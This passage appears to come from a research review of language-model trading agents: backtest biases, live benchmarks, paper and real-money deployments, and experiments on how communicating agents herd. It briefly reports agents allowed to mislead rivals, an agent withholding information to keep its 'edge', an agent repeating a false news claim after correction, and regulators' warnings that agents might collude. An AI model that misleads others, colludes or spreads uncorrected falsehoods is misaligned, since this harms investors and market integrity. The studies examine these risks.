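Wang, Zhu and colleagues, and Xue tested only single agents, and so did FINSABER, except when it used FinCon's share selector. Their findings about faulty tests still apply almost completely to teams, because a misdated headline gives a news-analyst agent the same unfair advantage whether or not it reports to a manager agent, and a rising market raises the value of any portfolio that holds shares.

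The finding that agents choose shares badly is less certain to hold in other settings. Wang's agents made one model call per decision, with no tools or long memory, and KTD-Fin's agents had no news or company accounts. A team of agents that studies filings in depth might find something they missed. Smaller companies might also offer more opportunities, because their share prices adjust to news more slowly. But if headlines about large companies contain almost no profitable information by the time an agent can trade, adding agents to discuss those headlines won't create any.

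*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* reports the strongest favourable result for a multi-agent team under stricter conditions. Four agents scored shares without seeing companies' names, and a trained program traded on their scores and reasoning. From January to the start of August 2025, the average Sharpe ratio was 1.40, with a variation of 0.22 across 20 runs. But chance market movements over seven months create much more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 1.3. The system's advantage was also smaller in steadily rising markets.

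Some flaws matter less in a comparison between a team and a single agent. If both use the same model, shares and dates, the model's memory of past events and a list of shares chosen with hindsight may raise both returns by similar amounts. This strengthens AlphaCrafter's comparison, in which the team earned 4.1 percentage points a year more than the single-agent version in China. That test used the same index as KTD-Fin and covered almost the same period.

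But differences in exposure would not cancel out. In KTD-Fin, the contribution from style ranged from 11.8 to 29.2 points across agents, a gap of 17.4 points, or nearly 8 points a year. AlphaCrafter's team could therefore have gained its 4.1 points by favouring styles that happened to do well, without choosing better shares within them. Applying KTD-Fin's calculation to the daily holdings of both versions would show how much of the lead was alpha.

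## What has happened in live markets?

No live test has shown that a team of agents trades better than one agent. In the most direct comparison, which lasted two months, three teams and a single agent all earned less on average than an investor who bought and held the same assets. Another team later won a live contest on Tesla shares that covered only 33 trading days. The paper-trading account of a multi-agent system earned more than twice as much as the American market, but it traded on fixed rules, without the system's language-model analysts.

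### Why live tests are clean but noisy

An agent in a live test has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, so the outcome can't be in its training data or in a misdated document. For this reason, *PortBench* (2026), a portfolio-management benchmark, includes a live mode that gives the model only information available by the previous market close. A live test also stops researchers from picking a period in which they already know the system would have done well, though they can still decide when to stop the test and which results to publish.

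But live tests produce evidence slowly. *PortBench* ran its live test for 12 trading days in July 2026. Over that period, the annualized Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of 4.6. The standard error falls to 2.5 over two months and 1.4 over six. Reducing it to 0.5 would take four years, and by then the models in the test would be long out of date.

### Agent Market Arena

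In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs on each of five language models from 1 August to 30 September 2025. Their benchmark, Agent Market Arena, covered Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Each day, every agent received the same prices and news summaries and chose to buy, sell or hold.

- **InvestorAgent** is the single-agent baseline. It stores its past decisions and tries to learn from their results.
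- **TradeAgent** follows the design of TradingAgents, the simulated trading firm.
- **HedgeFundAgent** has sixteen specialists, including imitations of famous investors such as Ben Graham, and two managers that combine their signals. Despite its name, it works differently from HedgeAgents, whose specialists each trade one type of asset.
- **DeepFundAgent** combines news and technical analysis with a memory of earlier changes to its portfolio.

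These are the returns averaged over the five models, calculated from the individual results:

| Design | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| InvestorAgent (single agent) | 25.0% | −6.1% | −4.2% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| TradeAgent | −6.6% | 1.5% | −6.6% | −6.6% | −4.6% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | 23.7% | −9.1% | 39.7% | 6.3% |
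| DeepFundAgent | −4.4% | 3.3% | −1.3% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

The single agent beat two of the three teams, mainly because of Tesla, whose shares rose by almost half. An agent that bought Tesla on most days would have done well without any skill at timing its trades. On the other three assets, InvestorAgent averaged −3.2%, behind DeepFundAgent's 2.5% and only slightly ahead of TradeAgent's −3.9%.

Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset had a higher return than buy-and-hold, which contradicts Qian and colleagues' conclusion that the agents consistently outperform it. Of those 23, 16 were on BioMarin, whose shares fell, and none was on Tesla. Qian and colleagues highlight InvestorAgent's Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla when it ran on GPT-4.1. Buy-and-hold had a ratio of 6.00, and the gap is much smaller than the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over two months, which is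 about 2.6.

The scoring may also have distorted the results. The benchmark calculates each day's return as

$$r_t = w_t\,\frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}}$$

where $P_t$ is the price and $w_t$ is 1 for a buy, −1 for a sell and 0 for a hold. The paper describes a hold as keeping the current position, but in this formula it earns nothing. An agent that bought Tesla on Monday and held it on Tuesday would miss Tuesday's gain. The formula also leaves out trading costs, which would have hurt the busiest agents most.

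### Did design matter more than the model?

Qian and colleagues found that changing the design affected returns more than changing the underlying model did. The designs' returns, averaged over all four assets, ranged from −4.6% to 6.3%, a spread of 10.9 percentage points. The models' returns ranged from −1.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 4.2% for GPT-4o, a spread of about 5.5 points.

This finding depends heavily on HedgeFundAgent, whose return, volatility, Sharpe ratio and drawdown on each asset are suspiciously identical for all five models. The paper attributes HedgeFundAgent's stability to its managers, which combine many signals and so reduce the influence of any one model. That could make the results similar, but it is unlikely to make them identical over about 200 daily decisions. Perhaps the models had no influence on the final decisions, or someone entered one set of results five times.

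Without HedgeFundAgent, the designs differ by up to 8.4 points and the models by up to 7.4, which is too close to say which matters more. For some designs, the choice of model made a large difference. TradeAgent gained 21.9% on Tesla with Gemini 2.0 Flash and lost 38.7% with GPT-4.1. The paper reports one result for each combination and no repeated runs, so some of that 61-point gap could be chance variation between runs.

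The arena also recorded a majority vote among the five models within each design. For DeepFundAgent, the vote earned 8.6% on Tesla and 9.5% on BioMarin, while the five separate versions averaged −4.4% and 3.3%. The paper cites the vote's returns when it calls DeepFundAgent the most consistent design. Across all four assets, voting beat the average version by 4.9 percentage points for DeepFundAgent, 1.0 for InvestorAgent and 0.5 for TradeAgent. These gains match the direction predicted by the earlier evidence on voting, but they come from a single two-month period.

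DeepFundAgent comes from DeepFund, an earlier live benchmark that tested several models in one multi-agent design. Qian and colleagues report that the test covered 24 days and five American shares (Apple, American Express, Bank of America, Coca-Cola and Chevron), and that performance followed similar trends whichever model the team used. They interpret this as a sign that a shared design leads to similar decisions. But trading the same five shares over the same few weeks would also make the teams' results alike. Because DeepFund tested only one design, it can't separate these explanations or compare a team with a single agent.

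### The 2026 contest

Agent Market Arena hosted a trading contest from 11 May 2026, this time deducting fees from returns. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (Rashid, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the team of agents that led the Tesla rankings in early July. Eight specialist agents each read one source, such as the day's news, quarterly reports or posts on a Reddit trading forum. A ninth agent combines their verdicts, giving the most weight to news. All nine run on GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

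For Bitcoin, the researchers used a rule with no language model. It takes a majority vote of three signals: the recent price trend, a momentum label supplied by the organisers, and an index of fear and greed in the cryptocurrency market.

| | Tesla: eight specialists | Bitcoin: three-signal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Return by 4 June | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| Return by late June | 13.5% | −5.3% |
| Buy and hold by late June | −14.8% | −22.9% |
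| Sharpe ratio | 4.10 | −1.09 |
| Rank | 1st | 13th |

In early June, the rule seemed the better system, but by the end of the month the team was far ahead. Rashid and colleagues consider this reversal their main result and warn against drawing conclusions from results on a single date. The two systems also traded different assets, so even the final figures don't show that a team beats a simple rule.

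Luck alone could produce a winner like this. The Tesla results cover 33 trading days, so the Sharpe ratio of 4.10 has a standard error of 2.8. If 13 agents with no skill entered and their returns were uncorrelated, the highest of their Sharpe ratios would average 4.6, by the same calculation as for the best of 12 backtested versions. If their returns had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be 3.3.

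The team's longer backtest on Tesla, from August 2025 to May 2026, was much less impressive:

| Strategy | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trading | 41.7% | 1.13 | 29.0% |
| Buy and hold | 37.9% | 0.96 | 29.9% |
| Fin-Analyst | 25.6% | 0.73 | 25.4% |
| One prompt that reads only the news | 21.7% | 0.94 | 14.3% |

The single prompt made one model call instead of up to nine and lacked the filings and forecasts that the team had. It earned 3.9 percentage points less but had a higher Sharpe ratio and a much smaller drawdown. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the team's design, and not just the news, drove its result. The team's higher return fits that reading, but its extra information could also explain it. A single agent with all eight sources would have been a better test.

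An ablation suggests that company announcements of major events were the most important source. Without the specialist that reads them, the team's return fell by 30.7 points, from a gain to a small loss. Removing the specialists on annual reports or company fundamentals raised the return by 2 to 3 points. The agents kept no memory of earlier decisions and sometimes repeated a wrong call for days.

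### An account that ran without its agents

In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system with two analyst agents, both running on Claude Haiku 4.5. One rates the news about each company, and the other assesses the wider economy. Ordinary code combines their reports with numerical data, chooses the portfolio and places the orders.

The system's paper account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account was also much riskier. Its maximum drawdown was 26.8%, against 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower.

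The agents did not contribute to this result, because the account ran on fallback rules for the entire period. The system uses these fixed rules, such as rating headlines with a word list, when an agent's report is missing or unreadable. The account's main strategy was to hold about ten stocks that had risen strongly over the past one to three months, a style that can raise returns without any skill from an agent.

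To estimate what the agents would have added, Jia and colleagues replayed the period in three versions. One used only the fixed rules, another used the agents' scores as advice, and the third also let the economy agent decide how much cash to hold. All three returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. Those returns are not reliable, because the replay produced returns about 26 percentage points above the real account's over the same dates. The small gap between the versions is more informative, because all three relied on the same replay.

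The news agent could hardly have made a difference, because the code gave it so little influence. After choosing the shares by their past returns, the code sets each one's raw weight to

$$0.95\,r + 0.05\left(\frac{c}{100}\right)^2$$

where $r$ runs from 0.2 for the weakest of the chosen shares to 3.0 for the strongest, and $c$ is a combined score from 0 to 100. The news rating makes up about 15% of $c$. If the agent changed its rating of a company from the worst possible to the best possible, $c$ might rise from 50 to 65, adding only 0.009 to a raw weight that is usually between 0.2 and 2.9. In the replay, using the news agent never changed which shares the system chose, and no share's portfolio weight changed by more than 0.09 percentage points. Yet this agent received about 130 of the 131 prompts sent on an average day.

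The economy agent had more power but rarely varied its advice. It could recommend five levels of buying or selling, which the code translated into cash holdings of 0% to 40%. On 113 of the 117 days with a readable report, it gave the same recommendation, which meant 5% cash. A version that always held 5% cash, with no model calls, earned nearly the same return. Chance could explain all the differences between these versions and the fixed rules.

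Even the few changes in its advice may have had little to do with the economy. When Jia and colleagues asked for a shorter report, the agent recommended "hold" on 60 of 119 days, compared with 4 of 117 in the original format, though its numerical scores barely changed. Under the system's rules, the new format alone would have raised average cash from about 5% to 7.5%.

The account's 34.5% gain and its drawdown therefore can't be attributed to the agents. The replays don't prove that the agents' analysis was worthless, because even a useful warning about a company would have had almost no effect on the portfolio. In a fair test, the analysis would have to influence which shares the system buys.

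### Thousands of agents with real money

The largest record of agents trading real money covers single agents, so it is evidence about deployment and not about teams of agents. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems they built. In the first, DX Terminal Pro, users funded 3,505 agents to trade 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because of jokes and online attention. Every agent ran on the same Qwen3 model and made a decision roughly every five minutes for 21 days in February and March 2026.

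Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its starting value. Yet users withdrew 92% of the total cryptocurrency they had deposited. This could be because larger accounts lost much less than smaller ones, but the paper does not explain the difference. Conditions were also unusually harsh, because each trade cost 2.3%, or about 4.6% to buy and resell a token, and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token.

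The agents often made the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. They shared a model and saw similar information, so this doesn't show that they were copying one another.

The second system started in June 2026 and has had more than 500 agents, most of them trading with pretend money at live prices. They trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Barton and colleagues compared them with people trading on the same exchange:

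| Measure, August 2026 | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Median time a position was open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The human sample comes from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may include too many successful traders. But the agents also lost money in absolute terms, about $217,000 by late July. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000, so most of the loss came from their trades.

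Some of the worst decisions came from settings outside the model. The agents typically took positions worth five times the money they put up, in both calm and volatile markets, largely because of users' risk settings. When Barton and colleagues recalculated past trades with an automatic exit after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the result improved by 39 basis points per trade, though the agents still lost money overall. As with FinCon's risk alerts, a single agent could use such a rule as easily as a team.

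Nearly identical systems can also get different results in live trading. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, and in one case, moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain. A team that beats a single agent by less than such gaps may only have traded at luckier times.

### Adoption by firms and private investors

Investment firms have started using agents, mostly without publishing evidence about the results. In Global Trading's *BlackRock jumps on agentic AI trend*, BlackRock's chief operating officer, Rob Goldstein, describes a research system called Asimov. Its agents work overnight, scanning research notes, company filings and emails for the teams that choose shares by studying companies. In controlled tests, teams of agents did best at this kind of parallel search. Goldstein discusses how widely BlackRock uses the system,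 but not whether its portfolios have improved.

In *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) make the fullest case for using agents in large institutions. They argue that human attention is the main constraint on investment decisions. An analyst can follow only 10 to 20 companies closely, and an investment committee may meet once a quarter. Agents could study every type of asset at once and compare many ways of building a portfolio, while people set the goals and limits.

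Ang and colleagues' system has 44 agents. Some estimate future returns for 18 types of asset. Another 21 each propose a portfolio, then review and vote on one another's proposals before a chief investment officer agent combines them. In a demonstration in March 2026, the system put 45% of the money in shares and 42% in bonds. Over the past 30 years, that portfolio would have had a maximum drawdown of 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. Ang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to holding fewer shares and stress that the demonstration is not evidence of outperformance.

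The demonstration also raises doubts about what the voting contributed. The agents' top-ranked method received 3.1% of the final weight, while the one they ranked 19th received 11.1%, the largest share. The researchers defend this as deliberate, because the final agent favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21. If so, a simple average might have produced much the same portfolio without the 42 reviews. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a critique with the same title, argues that such a system still needs active human oversight, especially when markets are under stress.

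Private investors are adopting agents too. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public lets users deploy agents to trade on real-world events through the prediction market Kalshi. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) describes agents managing real money. Investors may choose these agents for convenience or low cost as much as for good returns.

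Brian Kelly, the founder of Bracket22, a one-person firm that has disclosed its costs, works with four agents, according to *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Desmond tests trading strategies, Steffi studies price patterns, Doocy challenges the reasoning behind each idea, and Houston coordinates the others. Kelly keeps the specialists apart so that they reach their conclusions independently, then makes the final decision.

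Kelly estimates that the agents and their computing cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for his previous fund, which had seven or eight employees. Part of the saving may come from doing a simpler job, since Bracket22 manages only his own money. An annual cost of $40,000 would be 4% of a $1 million account, or 0.4% of a $10 million account. Kelly also says that he is at least ten times as productive, but he has not disclosed his returns, drawdowns or performance against a benchmark, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents have improved his trades.

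## What happens when trading agents can read one another?

Agents that read one another's messages start to use the same phrases within hours, and some groups also come to hold the same shares and sell them at the same time. But agents that never communicate also make many of the same trades, because they see the same news and often run on the same model. Herding is only the convergence caused by agents observing one another, so measuring it requires a comparison with agents that can't observe one another.

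Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, made this comparison in a live market. They gave 200 agents paper accounts of $100,000 each and followed them for seven American trading days, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Fifty agents ran on each of four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents on each model formed five groups of ten, with one group in each arrangement:

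- **Isolated** agents saw nothing from one another.
- On a **competitive board**, agents posted messages, and each agent's score was its return minus the group's average.
- On a **collaborative board**, the whole group shared one score, its average return.
- A **board with pings** was a collaborative board on which an agent could also wake a particular colleague.
- With **peer memory**, there was no board, but agents could read the notes that the others had published.

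Every agent's goal was to beat a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and agents could also buy that fund. They were never instructed to agree with or copy one another, and a fixed warning described peers' messages as "untrusted social information".

Each agent in these groups controlled only its own account, and no manager agent combined their views into one decision. The experiment therefore shows how communication affects agents that decide separately, as the agents of ten different investors would, but it can't show whether a team decides better than a single agent.

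### Separating influence from shared news

If two agents on the same board buy the same share, one may have copied the other, or both may have read the same headline. Fayaz and colleagues used three checks to distinguish these cases. They recorded everything each agent received before it acted, since an agent can't copy a message it hasn't seen. They compared each communicating group with the isolated group on the same model. They also used the order in which the agents started work each morning.

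The software started each model's 50 agents at most nine at a time, beginning 40 minutes before the market opened. The order changed daily and had no clear connection with the agents' earlier results. Suppose one agent starts at 12:50 and publishes a post at 13:00. A second agent that starts 30 seconds after the first can't see the post, but a third that starts at 13:20 can. If the third agent's decisions are more like the first's than the second agent's are, the post may be the reason.

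The third agent also starts closer to the market's opening, which could affect its trades even without the post. Agents in the isolated groups also started one after another but had no posts to read, so any difference between early and late starters in those groups came from timing alone. Fayaz and colleagues subtracted that difference to estimate how reading posts affected trades.

### Returns and shared holdings

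The 200 accounts together gained 0.62%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 1.86%. Only 35 accounts beat the fund. Part of the shortfall came from holding cash, but measured from the first day's close, the average account was still 1.23 percentage points behind a benchmark that invested the same fraction of its money in the fund. Chip stocks lost about $112,000, which cancelled most of the $122,000 gain on energy stocks. The models cost $7,259 to run, or about $36 per account. At that rate, a year of running them would cost about 1.3% of each account.

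Communication did not clearly improve returns. Over a single week, the four isolated groups gained 0.74% on average and the 16 communicating groups gained 0.59%, a small difference.

To measure how similar two accounts were, the researchers added up the part of each holding that the two had in common:

$$O_{ij} = \sum_a \min(w_{ia}, w_{ja})$$

Here $w_{ia}$ is the fraction of account $i$ held in share $a$. If one agent has 20% of its account in the chipmaker TSMC and another has 15%, TSMC adds 15 percentage points to their overlap. The figures below exclude the S&P 500 fund and are averages over all pairs in a group and all seven closes.

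| Underlying model | Isolated | Competitive board | Collaborative board | Board with pings | Peer memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 30% | 31% | 34% | 40% |
| Grok | 8% | 20% | 36% | 44% | 11% |
| Opus | 18% | 31% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Sol | 2% | 0% | 18% | 1% | 1% |

Overlap was much higher in all four of DeepSeek's communicating groups than in its isolated group. The same was true of all three of Grok's boards, but not of its peer-memory group. At least five agents in that group wrote that their peers' shares were crowded or that they would not copy their peers, though some then bought those shares. Sol's agents kept most of their money in the S&P 500 fund, so they had few other holdings to share.

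The study's main limitation is that each cell of this table describes a single group. One agent's persuasive case for chip shares on the first morning might have led the other nine to buy them, while a second group under the same arrangement might have bought something else. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because all four communicating groups differed from the isolated group in the same direction, but that one isolated group is the baseline for all four comparisons. Each arrangement also combines a channel with its own instructions and scoring, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

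Shared holdings made a group's result depend on fewer judgements, for better or worse. All ten agents on Grok's board with pings traded shares in the chipmaker Micron, and the group lost $13,300 on them. It lost 1.7% overall, the worst result of the 20 groups. DeepSeek's board with pings also had high overlap, but only two of its agents traded chip shares, and the group gained 2.0%. Grok's peer-memory group, where overlap was low, had the best result, a gain of 2.3%.

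The isolated groups show how easily shared habits could be mistaken for copying. All ten isolated Opus agents bought TSMC, as did all 40 Opus agents that could communicate. Five of the isolated agents bought it at the same price in the same second of the market's opening. Someone who watched only the message boards would probably have concluded that the idea spread from agent to agent.

### Words spread faster than trades

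Reading a post changed what agents wrote. On the 12 message boards, an agent was 6.8 percentage points more likely to reuse an eight-word phrase from a colleague's post if it started late enough to see that post (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8). Agents that started too close together to read each other's posts still shared a new phrase in 14% of cases, because they had received the same research or used the same template.

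Seeing a fresh post had no detectable effect on the same morning's trades. Two agents in a communicating group placed an order in the same share and direction on 21% of mornings, compared with 11% in isolated groups. But the estimated effect of seeing a fresh post was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, so a large immediate effect is unlikely but a moderate one remains possible. The agents may mostly have been carrying out plans based on messages from previous days.

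Trading rules spread more slowly. On 2 October, an agent on Opus's collaborative board proposed halving its holding in a chip fund if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market while other sectors rose. Five other agents on the board repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and all ten agents in the group had adopted it in their notes or reasoning before the market opened on 5 October. Only one Opus agent outside the group used it.

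Another shared rule probably did not spread through the board. All ten agents on Opus's board with pings adopted the same warning level for the interest rates on risky company debt, and three wrote that they had taken it from the board. But nine of the ten agents on Opus's competitive board chose that level on the same afternoon, although none of their posts mentioned it.

### Selling at the same time

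The most consistent difference was in the timing of sales. The researchers counted a sale as "in step" if another member of the group sold the same share within 30 minutes:

| Underlying model | Isolated | Four communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14% | 53% to 91% |
| Grok | 31% | 40% to 75% |
| Opus | 53% | 62% to 71% |
| Sol | 34% | 60% to 83% |

The share was higher in all 16 communicating groups than in the isolated group on the same model. Automatic stop orders accounted for 37 of the 314 in-step sales in communicating groups, so most were decisions that agents made at about the same time. The researchers think the agents were carrying out plans shared on earlier days, because a new post had no detectable effect on that morning's trades.

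The 16 out of 16 result is less decisive than it appears, because the comparisons use only four isolated groups, so one unusual baseline would affect four of them. Agents that own more of the same shares also have more chances to sell together. The researchers therefore compared only agents that had traded the same share in the same direction on the same day. Their trades fell within 30 minutes of each other more often in 14 of the 16 communicating groups than in the isolated ones. A software failure on the first day also cancelled 91 runs, all in communicating groups, so conditions were not quite equal.

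Agents can also communicate to try to avoid selling at the same time. Seven members of Opus's collaborative board posted the prices at which they would sell a third of their TSMC shares. Three explained that they had picked higher prices than their colleagues to keep the whole group from selling together. The share price never reached any of these levels, so the plan was not tested.

### An old attack reported as news

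On 6 October, an agent in DeepSeek's peer-memory group found a day-old Associated Press story about six American soldiers killed by an Iranian strike in Kuwait. At 13:01 it published notes describing the strike as a fresh escalation and a reason to keep the energy shares it held as a hedge. A second agent read the notes and repeated the story about two minutes later. A third used the story in its reasoning.

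A fourth agent checked and found that the attack had taken place in March and the article was a retrospective. It published a correction seven and a half minutes after the original claim, and the first agent received the correction the next day. But every later version of the first agent's notes, up to the end of the experiment on 9 October, still described the attack as new.

The shared notes spread the mistake but also let another agent correct it publicly. An isolated agent might have made the same error, but no other agent would have acted on it or pointed it out. The correction failed because the first agent did not revise what it had already written.

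In another case, a post on DeepSeek's board with pings wrongly said that Bank of America's shares were making new daily lows. Two agents that had received the post placed orders to sell some of their shares, citing it among other reasons. A third looked up the prices, reduced its planned sale and published a correction.

Reading one another may have led some agents to do less research of their own. DeepSeek agents made 3.8 research requests a day when isolated but only 2.1 to 2.7 in communicating groups, and Opus agents made 8.2 when isolated but only 5.0 to 6.0 in communicating groups. Most of their requests about a particular share repeated research that a colleague had already done that day, so the agents were not dividing the work efficiently. Across the four boards with pings, agents used them only 18 times in seven days.

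Opus's agents shared less when they were competing. None of the first 40 posts on their competitive board described the author's holdings, compared with 43 of 63 on their collaborative board over the same days. One agent reasoned that revealing its ideas "could erode my edge". Grok's agents also disclosed less when competing. Fewer than 1% of posts on their competitive board described holdings, compared with 15% to 34% on their other boards. Sol's agents rarely disclosed holdings on any board, while DeepSeek's disclosed them more often on their competitive board than on their collaborative ones.

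### Groups of five in 450 simulations

Shi and Hollifield (2025), in *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation*, had run a similar comparison on past data, with many more repetitions. Their groups had five agents, all on GPT-4o mini. Each month, every agent wrote a formula to choose among ten shares, and the system moved money towards the agents with the best returns. The researchers ran five arrangements on three sets of shares, 30 times each, over the 21 months from January 2024 to September 2025. These are the average total returns:

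| Arrangement | Technology | Mixed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 95.1% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Rankings only | 105.6% | 41.1% | 69.7% |
| Collaborative conversation | 99.9% | 47.2% | 72.7% |
| Collaborative conversation and rankings | 114.9% | 46.7% | 77.5% |
| Competitive conversation | 116.5% | 46.7% | 73.4% |

The best arrangement depended on which shares the agents traded. Competitive conversation performed best for technology shares, although its prompt allowed agents to mislead their rivals. Collaborative conversation performed best for the mixed set, but the three kinds of conversation were within about half a percentage point of one another there. None of the gains for finance shares was statistically significant. Scores for discussion quality had almost no correlation with returns (0.04).

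Shi and Hollifield's results are more favourable to communication than those of Fayaz and colleagues. But the agents that talked made more model calls, and the researchers did not give the isolated agents extra calls. All 30 runs used the same 21 months of prices, so the repetition doesn't rule out market luck.

The isolated agents ended up about as similar as the others. In the final month, the average correlation between two agents' holdings of technology shares was 0.87 in isolated groups and 0.86 to 0.90 in the rest. For each of the other two sets of shares, the correlations also differed little between arrangements. Shi and Hollifield attribute this to the agents having identical data and tools and to the system rewarding similar signals. The shared model probably contributed too. Communication had little room to raise correlations that were already this high, which may be why the extra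 convergence seen in DeepSeek's and Grok's groups did not appear here.

The paper's figures for the first month are unreliable, so it is hard to tell how far the agents converged. In all nine groups that held conversations, the starting correlation matches the group's discussion-quality score to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Another starting figure, −0.347, is below −0.25, the lowest possible average correlation among five agents if every pair is measured on the same data. The finding that isolated agents ended up equally similar depends only on the final figures, which don't have these problems.

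### Informational cascades

Herding can lead a group to a bad decision even when each member reasons sensibly. In 1992, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out a theory of informational cascades, in which people set aside their own information because other people's choices seem to outweigh it.

Suppose agents decide one after another whether to buy shares in Orrin Controls, the fictional valve maker. Each has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. If the first two agents buy, the third can infer that both had favourable clues. Even if its own clue is unfavourable, two of the three clues favour buying, so it buys. The fourth agent learns nothing from this purchase, because the third would have bought either way. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also buys, as does every agent after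 it.

If Orrin is in fact a bad investment, the chance that the first two clues are both wrong is 0.4², or 16%, and the chance that both are right is 0.6², or 36%. If the clues differ and the second agent follows its own, the process starts again with the third. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong decision is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.36} = 0.31$$

If 101 agents each followed their own clue and then voted, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The cascade does much worse because only the first few clues affect its outcome. In this example, agents that shared their clues as well as their decisions would avoid the problem.

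The message boards in the October experiment showed agents' reasons as well as their trades, and agents did not always follow one another. When one agent on Grok's board with pings sold all its Micron shares on 6 October, at least four others wrote that they had different selling prices. No other agent on that board sold Micron until 9 October.

Other experiments differ on how strongly language models herd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, some songs received far more than their appeal justified. The agents generally herded far more than people had in the original experiment, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*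 (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information.

How agents learn of others' choices may explain part of the disagreement. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which the prompt listed how many of a model's peers had chosen each answer. When the model instead had to work out its peers' opinions from a discussion, herding fell considerably and in some versions disappeared. A trading platform that displays how many agents have bought a share could therefore cause more herding than one that lets agents exchange arguments, though nobody has tested this with trades.

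### When many firms use the same models

Agents at different firms could sell at the same time without communicating. Suppose 50 funds own Orrin shares, and each fund's agent reacts to the same bad news by selling $1 million of them. If investors normally trade $20 million of Orrin shares in a day, $50 million of sales within half an hour would push the price down sharply, and the fall could trigger stop-loss orders at other funds. The October experiment could not show this effect because paper orders don't move prices. The earlier correlation formula implies that adding more firms would not remove an error that all their models share.

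Official bodies take this risk seriously but have little data on it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities around the world. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little empirical evidence that AI had affected markets by making firms trade alike. Only a few of the authorities that answered the FSB's survey collected data on the subject. Because no direct measures were available, the FSB suggested indirect ones, such as counting how many firms use each popular model.

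The FSB also cited a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variation and bid-ask spreads. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT to affect trading, but not that it led them to make the same trades.

Warnings became more frequent in 2026. The FSB's draft guidance in June warned that shared models and data could amplify herding in a downturn, The Asian Banker reports. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the final version in October set out 12 sound practices for financial institutions. The FSB did not intend them as an international standard, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FSB considers cyber risk a more urgent AI risk than herding. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" in a letter to the G20's finance ministers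 (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

The Bank of England told British lawmakers in April that it was running simulations of AI risks and would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Insurance Journal, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned in a June speech that agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same prompts. She added that investors still used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*.

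The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out whether agents herd and what authorities could do about it. Possible responses include circuit breakers and kill switches that limit or halt trading, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. In November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a further warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents might collude or make shares harder to buy and sell.

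Researchers can measure herding among human investors, for example by checking whether they buy or sell the same share together more often than chance would predict. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied such measures to live trading by agents. Such a study would also need a baseline of isolated agents to distinguish copying from the effects of shared news and shared models.

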